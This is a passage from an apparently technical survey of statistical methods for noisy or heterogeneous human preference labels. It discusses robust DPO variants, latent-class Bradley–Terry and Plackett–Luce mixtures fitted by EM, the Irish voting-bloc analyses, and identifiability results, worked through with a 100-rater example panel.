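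δ_i = max{0, ln(1/λ − 1) − (r_w − r_l)}.

For each comparison, the algorithm computes this value and then takes one training step on the reward model. The extra computation is negligible.

Under R3M, the correction caps each label's pull on the rewards at λ. In ordinary training, the pull is 1 − σ(r_w − r_l), which approaches 1 as the label contradicts the model more strongly. On the panel, the 38 detailed labels each pull with strength λ, and the concise labels balance them when 0.62(1 − p) = 0.38λ. The fitted rate is therefore p = 1 − 0.613λ for any λ below 0.62. A λ of 0.5 gives 0.69, 0.33 gives the correct 0.8, and 0.1 gives 0.94, but the pooled labels don't show which λ is right.

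Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error of the rewards is at most of order (s + m)/n, where s is the number of outliers, m is the number of prompt–response combinations and n is the number of comparisons. This bound approaches zero only if the number of outliers grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. If it grows with the square root of n, for example, 10,000 comparisons might contain 100 outliers and a million would contain 1,000, so the corrupted share falls from 1% to 0.1%. On the panel, 30% of raters dissent however many questions they answer, so the bound never approaches zero.

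The theorem also sets the penalty so high that every estimated δ_i is zero, because raising δ_i by one unit adds one unit of penalty but lowers the loss on that comparison by less than one unit. The bound therefore covers ordinary fitting as well. It shows that rare outliers do limited damage even if nobody corrects for them, so support for the correction itself has to come from experiments.

In their first set of experiments, Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots on labels generated from a known reward, to which they added three kinds of error: random mistakes on close calls, shortsighted judgments that favor recent moments, and flipped labels on the most clear-cut pairs. A return of 1 matches training on the true reward. R3M did better than standard training in 26 of 27 settings. With a moderate level of random mistakes, it raised the return from 0.67 to 0.85 for a four-legged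 robot and from 0.41 to 0.65 for a hopping one. It helped much less when corruption was severe. With a quarter of the labels wrong, all on clear-cut pairs, one robot's return rose only from 0.09 to 0.21.

The second set mainly used natural labels. Bukharin and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons and a dataset of summary comparisons. Claude 3 Sonnet then compared the outputs with those of the starting model on 800 prompts per task. The win rate rose from 59.9% with ordinary DPO to 64.1% with R3M on dialogue, and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. Sampling error on each figure is about 1.7 points, so the gains are suggestive. A simpler method that trains once, discards doubtful pairs and trains again scored 62.6% on summaries with twice the compute. R3M flagged 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons. Claude's choices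 matched the flagged labels less often than the rest, which could mean that the raters made mistakes or had a minority taste.

### Estimate the corrupted share as well

R3M limits the influence of a contradictory label but never reduces it to zero. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) proposed Hölder-DPO, in which a flipped label's influence falls to zero as the model's confidence that the label is wrong increases. Statisticians call this a redescending property. They prove that ordinary DPO and four of its variants, including rDPO and cDPO, lack it.

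Ordinary DPO minimizes a divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution lies from that of the data. Hölder-DPO replaces it with one that is less sensitive to improbable observations. If p_i is the model's probability for the ith recorded label, training minimizes the average of

−(1 + γ)p_i^γ + γp_i^(1+γ),

where γ controls how quickly the influence of improbable labels fades. On the panel, this objective gives a gap of 0.49/(2 − γ) for any γ below 2. At γ = 1 that is the pooled gap of 0.49, and at about 1.65 it is the majority's true gap of 1.39. At γ = 2, which Fujisawa and colleagues use throughout their main experiments, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so only the length of training limits how strong the fitted preference becomes.

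Its most distinctive feature is an estimate of ε that needs no clean validation data. The method adds a scaling factor to the model. If the objective ignores flipped labels, the model only has to match the clean share of the data, so the best scaling factor is about 1 − ε. For a trained model this gives

estimated ε = 1 − (Σp_i)(Σp_i^γ) / (NΣp_i^(1+γ)).

The analyst sets a negative result to zero. She then ranks the labels by p_i and treats the lowest-ranked share ε as mislabeled.

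The estimate assumes that flipped labels have probabilities close to zero under the correct model, and it is exact if all clean labels also have the same probability. In preference data, clean labels usually vary in probability. Suppose that all 100 raters on a panel prefer the concise response 80% of the time and that no label is corrupt. With the correct probabilities, 80 labels at 0.8 and 20 at 0.2, the formula at γ = 2 gives an ε of 0.14, because it counts part of the ordinary variation in a Bradley–Terry model as corruption.

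Fujisawa and colleagues tested Hölder-DPO in three experiments by deliberately flipping labels. In the first, they trained GPT-2 Large to continue movie reviews, using 10,000 pairs in which an automatic sentiment classifier clearly preferred one continuation, and flipped 10% to 40% of the labels. Hölder-DPO earned the highest average reward at every level, and its estimate of ε was accurate when up to 20% of labels were flipped. With 40% flipped, the estimate was only 0.24 at γ = 2, and it ranged from 0.24 to 0.44 as γ varied between 1 and 8. In the second experiment, on a cleaned version of Anthropic's dialogue data, the estimates were nearly perfect. In the third, on a multilingual dataset with 40% of labels flipped, GPT-4 preferred an 8-billion-parameter model's answers 63% of the time after training with Hölder-DPO and 58% after training with DPO.

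The method estimated that about 25% of the labels in the original Anthropic data, without added flips, were corrupted. Removing the flagged pairs improved every training method that Fujisawa and colleagues tried, so the flagged labels were probably unhelpful for training. But in many of these pairs, both responses gave information that the model should have refused to give, and raters may simply disagree about which response is worse. R3M, with a different base model and its own tuned penalty, had flagged only 1.2% of comparisons in the same dataset, a difference of about a factor of twenty. The true share is unknown, so an analyst can't rely much on either estimate.

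### Give each label a reliability weight

The newest method in this line, Reliability-Weighted DPO (October 2026), can reverse a label as well as discount it. Luo and colleagues give each comparison a weight w_i between 0 and 1 and set

P(recorded label i) = w_i p_i + (1 − w_i)(1 − p_i).

A label with weight 1 counts as in ordinary DPO, one with weight ½ has no effect, and one with weight 0 counts as a vote for the other response. The procedure works as follows:

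1. Train with ordinary DPO, with every weight at 1.
2. Divide each label's score gap by a robust measure of the spread of all the gaps, so that the weights don't depend on the model's overall confidence.
3. Keep the weight at 1 if the model agrees with the label or contradicts it only mildly, and otherwise lower it by a formula that depends on how strong the contradiction is.
4. Retrain with the new weights, and repeat steps 2 to 4.

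A penalty on −log w_i rises at first as the weight falls, then levels off, so the weight of a strongly contradicted label can reach zero. In the language-model experiments, the first pass would have cut the weight to 0.66 for a label that contradicted the model by two units of spread.

Luo and colleagues also work out how well a single label can show whether someone flipped it. Even an analyst who knows the true scores, and considers a flip as likely as not, will misjudge a label with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), where d is the score gap. For a gap of ln 4, that is 20%. Finding every flip among n comparisons requires gaps of about ln n or more. For 20,000 comparisons, that is a gap of about 10, or odds of 20,000 to one.

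Unlike the theory for R3M, Luo and colleagues' theory allows a fixed share of flipped labels. They show that their method recovers the direction of the preferences and nearly all the flips. However, they assume a linear model in which preferences become stronger without limit as the data grow, so honest raters almost never disagree. But two members of the panel's majority disagree 32% of the time. The theory also requires a first fit that points in nearly the right direction. Luo and colleagues note that a minority whose flips depend on features of the responses can prevent this. People who like long answers are such a minority. The theorems also do not cover the settings used for the language model.

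Their simulations used a linear model with up to 40% of the labels flipped, and tuned every method on clean validation data, which an analyst seldom has. When the flips were random, the average relative error was 0.63 for DPO, 0.41 for trimming, 0.39 for an R3M-style correction and 0.38 for the new method. When the flips depended on a feature, which is closer to a coherent minority, the error was 0.67 for DPO and 0.53 for the new method, compared with 0.17 for a fit to the correct labels. All the robust methods left most of the error that the flips added. Clear-cut flips were much easier to find. The new method flagged 95% of them and 0.8% of the clean labels, and trimming was similar, at 94% and 0.4%.

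For the language-model test, Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 comparisons and flipped up to 30% of the labels at random. A separate reward model scored the answers to 2,000 prompts against those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels, so a score of 50 means equal quality. PLC-DPO, another 2026 method, blends each label with its reverse.

| Win rate (%) | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
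|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO, given the flip rate | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO, given the flip rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability-Weighted DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

As on the panel, smoothing made things worse. The two newest methods kept their win rates as the flips increased, but neither identified the flipped labels accurately. Reliability-Weighted DPO flagged only 30–31% of the flips, along with 11–13% of the clean labels, and at most half of its flags were correct. PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly over flipped and clean labels and did just as well. Random flips are the easiest case because they don't favor any particular kind of response. The experiment doesn't show how either method would treat thirty people who consistently prefer detail.

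### When half the raters may be corrupt

All of these methods treat the majority of raters as honest. If half the raters may be corrupt, no method can guarantee a single correct answer because, as Qiao and Valiant pointed out, the data could be the same whichever half were honest. Datar and colleagues use this argument to prove that once corrupt raters make up half the total, no algorithm can come close to the true scores with probability above one half for every possible set of scores.

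A list-decodable method gets around this limit by returning a short list of candidates instead of a single answer. If at least a share α of the raters are reliable and agree with one another, the method guarantees that one of the candidates is close to the truth. The list can be short because there can be at most 1/α separate groups of raters that large.

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, use this idea to find the best items in a large collection, even if the unreliable raters are a majority and collude. Such a majority could copy the reliable raters' behavior but shuffle the items, and the ratings alone would not show which raters were reliable. So the project's operator rates a few randomly chosen items herself.

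The method first estimates a list of top items for every rater, under a constraint that favors a small number of distinct lists. It can't group raters by comparing their answers directly, because most pairs of raters have no items in common. It then scores each list against the operator's ratings and averages the share α of lists that match best. Steinhardt and colleagues show that the number of ratings the operator needs to supply doesn't depend on how many raters there are. To pick out the better half of the items with an average quality loss of at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the operator needs on the order of 200 ratings, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The number required of each rater is far less realistic. If 30% of raters are reliable, the same formula gives about 740,000 ratings per rater, although Steinhardt and colleagues say this figure is probably not the best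 possible.

Such a list is close to what a latent-class model produces. An analyst who assumes only that at least 30% of the panel's raters are reliable has to allow for up to three groups, and the seventy and the thirty are both large enough to be among them. A latent-class model would also estimate each group's size and scores, but it assumes that each group follows its own Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce model. The list method assumes nothing about the unreliable raters, so some of its candidates may not describe any real group. The operator then chooses a candidate using her own ratings, so if she likes detailed answers, she will choose the thirty's.

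## Fit a latent-class model

A latent-class model gives the panel's dissenters their own set of scores, and the analyst doesn't need to know beforehand who they are. She jointly estimates each class's scores, its share of the raters, and each rater's probability of belonging to it, usually with the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm. The algorithm is short and easy to run, but it can converge to a poor solution. It also assigns raters only to classes the analyst included in the model.

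### Treat each rater as one unit

Suppose that there are K classes, that class k contains a share π_k of the raters, and that its members share the scores θ_k. The analyst fixes K before fitting, and normally compares several values. The likelihood is

L = ∏_r Σ_k π_k P_k(r),

where the product runs over raters and P_k(r) is the probability that a member of class k gives all of rater r's answers. For comparisons, P_k(r) is a product of Bradley–Terry probabilities, one per answer. For a ranking, it is the Plackett–Luce probability.

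The sum over classes stands outside the product over a rater's answers because she stays in one class throughout. An analyst who treats each label as its own unit swaps the two:

L = ∏_r ∏_a Σ_k π_k P_k(a),

where a runs over the answers of rater r. This version draws a new class for every answer, so it loses the panel's two groups entirely. As with anonymous labels, any weights and rates that average to the pooled 0.62 fit equally well.

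When the model assigns a class to each rater, all her answers provide evidence about her class. Each detailed answer multiplies by four the odds that she belongs to the minority, and each concise answer divides them by four. One detailed answer raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.63. Eight detailed answers and two concise ones multiply the odds by 4⁶, or 4,096, and raise the probability from 0.3 to 0.999.

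A ranking contains several choices by the same person, so even one ranking per rater carries some of this information. Analysts who split rankings into pairs have to keep each ranking's pairs together, because treating them as separate answers would count the same evidence more than once. Francis, Dittrich and Hatzinger (2010), in *Modeling Heterogeneity in Ranked Responses by Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood*, fitted Bradley–Terry classes to a survey in which 12,216 Europeans ranked six sources of science news. Each ranking yields 15 comparisons, but they aren't independent, because someone who ranks television above radio and radio above the internet must rank television above the internet. They therefore modeled each respondent's whole pattern and assigned probability only to the 720 patterns that a ranking can produce.

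### The EM algorithm

If the analyst knew each rater's class, she could fit an ordinary model to each class. If she knew the scores, she could calculate how likely each rater is to belong to each class. EM alternates between these two calculations. Gormley and Murphy (2007), in *Exploring Voting Blocs within the Irish Electorate*, used it to fit mixtures of Plackett–Luce models to voters' rankings of candidates. The procedure is as follows:

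1. Start with a guess at the class weights and at each class's scores.
2. Calculate each rater's posterior class probabilities, z_rk = π_k P_k(r) / Σ_l π_l P_l(r).
3. Refit the scores of each class k to everyone's answers, giving rater r's answers the weight z_rk.
4. Set each π_k to the average of z_rk over all raters.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the likelihood has almost stopped rising.

Step 3 has no direct solution, because each item's score also appears in the denominators of its rivals' probabilities. The usual remedy is to replace the log-likelihood with a simpler function that touches it at the current scores and lies below it everywhere else, and to maximize that function instead. If w_ki = exp(θ_ki), this gives the update

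new w_ki = old w_ki × (times raters chose i) / (times the old scores predict they would choose i),

with both counts weighted by z_rk. An item that raters chose more often than predicted moves up. The formula works for comparisons and for rankings, since a ranking is a series of choices.

On the panel, the algorithm finds the two groups quickly. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each of the seventy picks the concise response exactly 8 times in 10 and each of the thirty exactly twice. The analyst starts with equal weights and a poor guess at the rates:

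| | Weight of class 1 | Concise rate in class 1 | Concise rate in class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| After one round | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| After two rounds | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

In the first round, each of the seventy has a 0.92 probability of belonging to class 1, and each of the thirty has a 0.08 probability. By the second round, these probabilities are within 0.003 of 1 and 0, respectively.

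### What can go wrong

EM never lowers the likelihood, but *Mixtures of Experts Models* (Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter, 2018) notes that it may stop at a local maximum or even a saddle point. On the panel, EM gets stuck if both classes start with identical scores. Every rater's posterior probabilities then equal the class weights, so step 3 gives both classes the pooled rate of 0.62 and nothing changes afterwards. The log-likelihood at that point is −664, compared with −561 for the two groups.

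The standard precaution is to run the algorithm many times from different starting values. Francis and colleagues used fifty sets for every model and kept the best result. Gormley and Murphy (2008), in *A Mixture of Experts Model for Rank Data*, instead ran 500 rounds on a simpler model, then built up to a complicated one in stages. Both approaches make a bad solution less likely but don't guarantee the best one.

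EM also slows down as it nears a solution, so a small gain in one round doesn't prove that the remaining gains will add up to little. Gormley and Murphy use Aitken's method to decide when to stop. It estimates the final log-likelihood from the rate at which the gains shrink. If the last three rounds raised the log-likelihood by 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the estimated total remaining gain is 0.2.

Class labels are arbitrary, so swapping the labels of the panel's majority and minority classes leaves the likelihood unchanged. Four classes can be labeled in 24 ways. This doesn't matter in a single EM run, but it can ruin a Bayesian analysis that averages thousands of random draws of the parameters. If the labels swap halfway through, both classes appear to have a concise rate of 0.5 on average. Mollica and Tardella started their sampler from the EM solution, drew 22,000 sets of parameters, discarded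 the first 2,000 and relabeled the rest so that the classes matched from draw to draw. Several relabeling methods gave very similar results. An analyst who compares EM runs from different starting points has to match the classes in the same way.

Very small classes are another hazard. A class with two or three members can fit their answers almost perfectly, and if none of them chose a particular item, the update sets that item's w to zero and its score to minus infinity. Larger classes can reach extremes too. In one Irish poll Gormley and Murphy analyzed in 2007, a bloc with 14% of the voters had an estimated support of 1.00 for one candidate and 0.00 for the other four. The risk depends on the number of members, not the percentage. The smallest of the fifteen blocs they found in a Dublin constituency held only 2% of the vote, but that was about 600 people, whereas 2% of the panel is two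 raters.

Francis and colleagues recommend checking every solution for classes that are too small or whose scores barely differ. A prior distribution can keep the scores finite. In Mollica and Tardella's version of the update, a suitable prior adds a fixed amount to each class's count of choices for each item, as if the class had chosen every item once more than it did. Their analyses used nearly flat priors, which give almost no such protection.

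The uncorrected standard errors from step 3 are too small, because that step treats the class probabilities as known. In Francis and colleagues' survey, correcting for this raised the standard errors of some age effects from 0.012–0.013 to 0.018–0.019, an increase of nearly half. They describe the two sets as relatively close, but the correction would matter for any borderline result. It matters most when raters give few answers, because their classes are least certain.

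The analyst can correct the standard errors by calculating the curvature of the full likelihood after EM converges, or by fixing one parameter at zero, refitting the model and measuring how much worse it fits. If an estimate is 0.2 and fixing it at zero raises the deviance (minus twice the log-likelihood) by 100, its standard error is 0.2/√100, or 0.02.

### The same rater under two models

Consider a rater who chose the concise response 2 times in 10. One analyst fits a contamination model in which 70% of raters choose it with probability 0.8 and the other 30% toss coins. The two explanations of this rater's answers have the following weights:

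- majority preference: 0.7 × 0.8² × 0.2⁸ = 0.0000011
- coin-tossing: 0.3 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.00029

Dividing the second by the sum gives a probability of 0.996 that the rater is corrupted, so her answers will have almost no weight in the next update of the majority's scores.

Another analyst fits two preference classes and a small class of coin-tossers, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

- first class: 0.6 × 0.8² × 0.2⁸ = 0.0000010
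- second class: 0.3 × 0.2² × 0.8⁸ = 0.0020
- coin-tossing: 0.1 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.0001

Now the rater belongs to the second class with probability 0.95, and her answers help determine that class's scores. The second analyst treats these answers as a preference, whereas the first treats them as errors. The table adds two other raters for comparison.

| Concise choices out of 10 | Contamination model: corrupted | Two classes plus coin-tossers: first class | Second class | Coin-tossers |
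|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A posterior probability is relative to the explanations the analyst has put into the model, and it can be close to 1 when all of them are poor. The 0.996 is therefore not strong evidence of coin-tossing. Someone who tosses coins chooses the concise response two times or fewer in ten only 5% of the time. Coin-tossing gets a high probability in the first model because the only alternative there, a majority rater who went against her own taste eight times out of ten, is far less likely still.

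The misfit also distorts the rest of the contamination model. If the first analyst lets EM re-estimate the weights and the majority's scores from ten answers per rater, the share of coin-tossers grows from 30% to about 45% of the panel. This group now includes the thirty and many majority raters who happened to choose the concise response six times or fewer. The estimated rate for everyone else rises from 0.8 to 0.84. This error is smaller than the one from trimming the same panel, which gives a rate of 0.89, but the model badly overestimates how many raters are careless.

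### The noise class

The coin-tossers in both models form a noise class, a component in which every answer is equally likely. A noise class is a corruption distribution Q with no unknown parameters, and it is also a Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce class in which all items have the same score. A model with one preference class and one noise class is therefore both a contamination model and a two-class mixture.

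In work on rankings, the idea of a noise class goes back at least to Murphy and Martin (2003), *Mixtures of distance-based models for ranking data*. In a distance-based model, each class has a central ranking, and other rankings become less probable the further they are from it. A spread parameter controls how fast the probability falls, and when it is zero, all rankings are equally likely. Gormley and Murphy credit Murphy and Martin with showing that a noise class is useful in such mixtures, and they extended it to Plackett–Luce models by giving every candidate equal support. In their analyses, the noise class accounted for voters who fitted none of the main blocs, so Gormley and Murphy didn't need extra classes for those voters.

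A third possibility lies between a noise class and a class with its own preferences. *Concentric mixtures of Mallows models for top-k rankings* (Collas, 2020) studies a population of experts and non-experts who share one central ranking but follow it with different precision. In a Bradley–Terry model, the equivalent is a class whose members all have a trust value between 0 and 1, as Hosseini and colleagues define it. A rater on the panel with a trust value of one half chooses the concise response two times in three. A rater with any positive trust value still favors the concise response, so this kind of class can include the inattentive raters but not the thirty who prefer detail.

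A rater can be assigned to the noise class without being careless or indifferent if she judged the responses by something that the other classes don't capture. On the panel, a rater who always picks the funnier response would seem to choose at random if humor is unrelated to length. An additional class could capture her taste if enough raters shared it, but otherwise she would probably be assigned to the noise class.

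A few answers per rater aren't enough to assign raters to the noise class reliably. In the table above, a rater who splits her ten answers evenly has only a 0.51 probability of belonging to it, because raters in both preference classes sometimes split evenly too. If she chose the concise response in 12 of 25 comparisons, the probability would be 0.97.

### Class weights that depend on the rater

So far, every rater has had the same chance of belonging to a class before the analyst looks at her answers. If the organizers recorded her age or occupation, the analyst can let that chance vary. She replaces π_k with

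ln(π_rk / π_r1) = β_k0 + β_k1 x_r1 + β_k2 x_r2 + …,

where x_r1, x_r2 and so on are rater r's characteristics and class 1 serves as the baseline. This is a mixture-of-experts model, and *MiCRo* uses a similar idea when it makes the weights depend on the prompt. Only step 4 of EM changes: instead of averaging the posterior probabilities, the analyst fits a logistic regression to them.

Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter illustrate the model with 200 simulated people in two clusters. The first cluster contains 75 women and 17 men, and the second contains 23 women and 85 men. The estimated coefficient for being male is 2.79, so a man's odds of belonging to the second cluster are about 16 times a woman's (exp(2.79) ≈ 16). The joint model also gives a standard error (0.36) and uses sex to help estimate the clusters, whereas an analyst who fitted the clusters first and then tabulated them by sex could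 find only the same pattern.

This has a drawback when raters give few answers. Suppose that 80% of one age group on the panel prefers detail, compared with 30% of raters overall. In a two-class model, a rater in that age group who splits her ten answers evenly has a 0.8 probability of belonging to the detail class. That figure comes entirely from her age, because her answers favor neither class. If she had chosen the detailed response eight times out of ten, her age would hardly matter.

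Characteristics can also enter the scores. Gormley and Murphy's *Clustering ranked preference data using sociodemographic covariates* compares models in which characteristics affect the weights, the scores, both or neither. If age affects the weights, older raters are more likely to belong to the detail class, but the class has the same tastes at every age. If age affects the scores, tastes within each class shift with age. Francis and colleagues let characteristics affect the scores for their survey. This can fit better, but the classes are harder to interpret. With four options for each of six characteristics, there are 4,096 possible models for every value of K.

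Classes may stand in for characteristics that the analyst left out of the model. Francis and colleagues included only age and sex, then compared the classes with the respondents' countries. Italians were unusually likely to be in a class that preferred scientific magazines and education as sources, and Germans and Austrians in one that preferred television and radio. A class that looks like a shared taste may partly reflect which sources are available in a country.

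### Voting blocs in Ireland

Gormley and Murphy's 2008 analysis applied covariate-dependent weights to Ireland's 1997 presidential election, in which voters ranked five candidates. The data came from a poll of about 1,100 people a month before the vote. Their model allowed for voters who take less care over lower preferences, but the estimates showed almost no sign of this, so it was in effect a Plackett–Luce mixture. Of the six characteristics in the poll, their selection procedure kept age and satisfaction with the government, and it settled on four blocs:

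- a conservative bloc that favored Mary McAleese, the governing party's candidate, and Rosemary Scallon, an independent
- a small, younger bloc behind Adi Roche, a liberal backed by the Labour party
- the largest bloc, which strongly favored McAleese and gave some support to Mary Banotti, the main opposition party's candidate
- a bloc behind Banotti, with the rest of its support spread more evenly.

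The odds of belonging to the Roche bloc instead of the conservative one fell by a factor of more than 100 between the youngest and the oldest respondents. Satisfaction with the government had an effect in the expected direction, but the estimate was much less certain. Dissatisfied people had 3.5 times the odds of being in the Banotti bloc instead of the conservative one, compared with people who had no opinion of the government (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 11.4).

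A year earlier, Gormley and Murphy had modeled the same poll without voter characteristics. They found one bloc, which supported the three best-known candidates, and a noise class with 40% of the electorate. Comparing the two analyses, they concluded that the noise class had combined the conservative bloc with part of the Banotti bloc. An analyst who stopped at the first model could have dismissed 40% of the respondents as undecided or careless, although many of them apparently had recognizable political views.

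Besides the voters' characteristics, the analyses differed in their classes, because the 2008 model had four preference blocs and no noise class. Some later evidence suggests that the conservative voters were a real group. In an exit poll of 2,498 voters, the plain mixture found a bloc that gave Scallon by far the most support, and no noise class. But Scallon had gained ground during the campaign, so part of this bloc may have formed after the first poll. The bloc's estimated size of 14% also has a standard error of 8 points. The Roche bloc had disappeared by then, as her support collapsed during the campaign.

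Gormley and Murphy judged the blocs largely by whether they made sense in Irish politics. That check is useful, but blocs can make political sense even if the ballots don't uniquely determine them. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) cites the four Irish blocs as an example of how analysts interpret such mixtures, and warns that these interpretations can be wrong if different classes and scores would produce the same distribution of rankings.

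## Check that the classes can be recovered

EM always returns a set of classes, even if a very different set would fit the data equally well. Before interpreting the classes, the analyst needs to know whether her kind of data determines them. Two published results on this question both hold, but under different assumptions. One paper proves that anonymous comparisons can identify two classes, and another concludes that binary comparisons can't identify differing preferences.

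### Two populations with the same short rankings

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses, A, B, C and D. In one population, half the raters rank them ABCD, from best to worst, and half rank them BADC. In another, half rank them ABDC and half BACD. In both populations, half the raters prefer A to B, half prefer C to D, and everyone puts A and B above C and D. The populations differ only in how these preferences are paired. Raters who prefer A to B also prefer C to D in the first population, but prefer D to C in the second.

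A ranking of two or three responses can't reveal both of a rater's preferences, because those preferences involve all four responses. Such rankings therefore have the same distribution in both populations, and collecting more of them doesn't help tell the populations apart. Naming a favorite from all four doesn't help either, since it shows only whether the rater prefers A to B. A full ranking reveals both preferences, as do two comparisons from the same rater, A against B and C against D.

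*Active Learning for Non-Parametric Choice Models* (2022) proves that no method can uniquely recover the types in a population that contains an "indistinguishable" pair of rankings. It also finds that such pairs are likely even if the types are random.

The raters in the four-response example always follow their rankings, but Plackett–Luce raters sometimes depart from theirs, and how often they do so can help distinguish the two populations. Suppose that each class gives its four responses weights of 64, 16, 4 and 1, in its own order. Raters then choose A over C 94.1% of the time in the first population and 89.2% in the second, so we can distinguish the populations using only pairwise comparisons. With weights of 10⁹, 10⁶, 10³ and 1, the difference shrinks to 0.05 percentage points. Recovering classes from short answers such as these therefore depends on how well the model describes raters'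 inconsistency.

### When every rater ranks the same items

*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, by Zhao, Piech and Xia, gives the main results for full rankings. If every rater ranks the same m items, a mixture of k Plackett–Luce classes can be identifiable only if m is at least 2k. With fewer items, two different mixtures can produce the same distribution of rankings.

Their proof gives a recipe for building such doubles. In each class, all items except one have equal scores, so the data consist only of how often that item comes first, second and so on. Here is a case with three responses, a, b and c, where b and c always have equal weights:

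| | Share of raters | Chance of ranking a first | Chance of ranking b first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 70% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| | 30% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Population 2 | 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| | 20% | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Everyone in the first population favors a, whereas a fifth of the second population prefers b and c to a. In both populations, a comes first in 52% of rankings, second in 29.3% and third in 18.7%, and b beats c half the time. We therefore can't tell from the rankings whether any raters prefer b and c to a.

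For two classes, four items are always enough. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that 2k items are enough for any larger number of classes, k. They also prove a weaker guarantee that allows many more classes. With m items, where m is at least six, a mixture of up to ⌊(m−2)/2⌋! classes is generically identifiable. This means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, like the diagonal of a square. The formula allows two classes for six items, six for eight and 24 for ten. These results explain the paper's warning about Gormley and Murphy's four Irish blocs. There were only five candidates, so four classes are too many for strict identifiability, and the generic guarantee, which needs at least six, doesn't apply.

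The proof of the generic result shows why it matters that the answers come from the same rater. Zhao and colleagues split the items into three groups. Once a rater's class is fixed, her order within one group is independent of her order within the others, so each ranking provides three separate pieces of evidence about the same class. An earlier theorem by Allman and colleagues gives conditions under which three such pieces determine the classes.

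The same theorem covers linked comparisons. Three binary answers per rater are enough to identify two classes if the classes' choice rates differ on all three pairs. They do differ on the panel of 100 raters, where the rates are 0.8 and 0.2. Two answers per rater wouldn't be enough on this panel. If every pair has the same rate within a class, two answers give only two independent frequencies, but the analyst has to find three numbers: the size of one class and both rates.

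### Anonymous comparisons from a shared pool

Without linked answers, the analyst has only one pooled rate per pair. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that two Bradley–Terry classes of unknown size are still generically identifiable from anonymous comparisons if there are at least five items and the analyst knows the rate for every pair. If raters pick the best of three instead, four items are enough.

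The threshold is five items because with fewer there are more unknowns than equations. For n items, two classes have 2(n−1) score differences and one unknown share, making 2n−1 unknowns, and each of the n(n−1)/2 pairs gives one rate. Four items therefore give six rates for seven unknowns, while five give ten rates for nine. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues rewrite them as polynomials and use computer algebra to check, for one particular set of scores, that no other set produces the same rates. A general theorem extends this result to almost all scores, and induction extends it to more than five items.

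They don't resolve the case of mixtures with more than two classes. By the same count, three classes would need at least seven items and four would need at least nine, but their paper doesn't show that these numbers are enough.

Some of the exceptions are important. In Zhang and colleagues' example, half the raters score two items above the rest and the other half score both equally far below, so every pair splits 50:50. Every pair also splits 50:50 if half the raters like the first item and dislike the second, while the other half do the reverse.

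The panel is another exception. As shown earlier, its pooled rate of 0.62 also arises if 40% of raters favor concise responses and the rest choose at random. Both populations are mixtures of two Bradley–Terry classes, and they produce the same pooled rate on every pair. If scores are random, one class's scores rarely reverse the other's exactly, but saboteurs and software faults can produce exact reversals. The analyst therefore can't dismiss this exception when deciding whether dissent is corruption.

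### When tastes can vary in any way

In the model used by Chidambaram and colleagues, each rater gives her own weights β to known features of a response, such as relevance and style, and the score is the weighted sum. The weights can follow any distribution, so raters don't have to fall into a few classes. Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that one binary answer from each rater can't identify this distribution, even with infinitely many raters. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the result more cautiously, stating that pairwise labels can be insufficient without additional structure.

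The earlier example of two equal and opposite camps, here with weights β and −β, proves that binary answers can't guarantee recovery of the classes in every population. It doesn't show that, for a typical population, a different mix of raters would produce the same answers. For any response, the probability that a rater with weights β chooses it and the probability that a rater with weights −β chooses it add up to one, so the pair's pooled answers match those of two raters tossing coins. The pooled rates therefore depend only on the difference between the share of raters at β and the share at −β. On the panel, that difference is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is why 40% with a preference and 60% tossing coins produce the same answers.

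Binary answers determine the types under this model if the population has finitely many types, none of them indifferent and no two of them opposites, and the features vary enough. The logistic function, expanded around a zero score gap, contains every odd power of the gap, so the rates for small differences in features determine all the odd moments of β. These moments determine the difference between the shares at β and −β for every β. When no two types are opposites, those differences give the class sizes. If tastes instead vary continuously around indifference, most raters have an opposite somewhere in the population, so the differences usually no longer give the shares.

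A choice among three responses distinguishes the mixture from the contamination model. Suppose the panel's raters see one concise response and two detailed ones. Under Plackett–Luce, someone who favors brevity chooses the concise response two times in three, and someone who favors detail chooses it one time in nine. The 70/30 population chooses it 50% of the time, compared with 46.7% if 40% favor brevity and the rest choose at random. With about 900 answers, the difference between these rates would be two standard errors.

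For the general case, Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a theorem by Fox and colleagues from econometrics. One choice among at least three options per rater identifies the whole distribution of β under three further conditions:

- The moments of the distribution don't grow too fast, which holds for most common distributions.
- The features vary in every direction, including close to zero.
- The responses a rater sees don't depend on her tastes.

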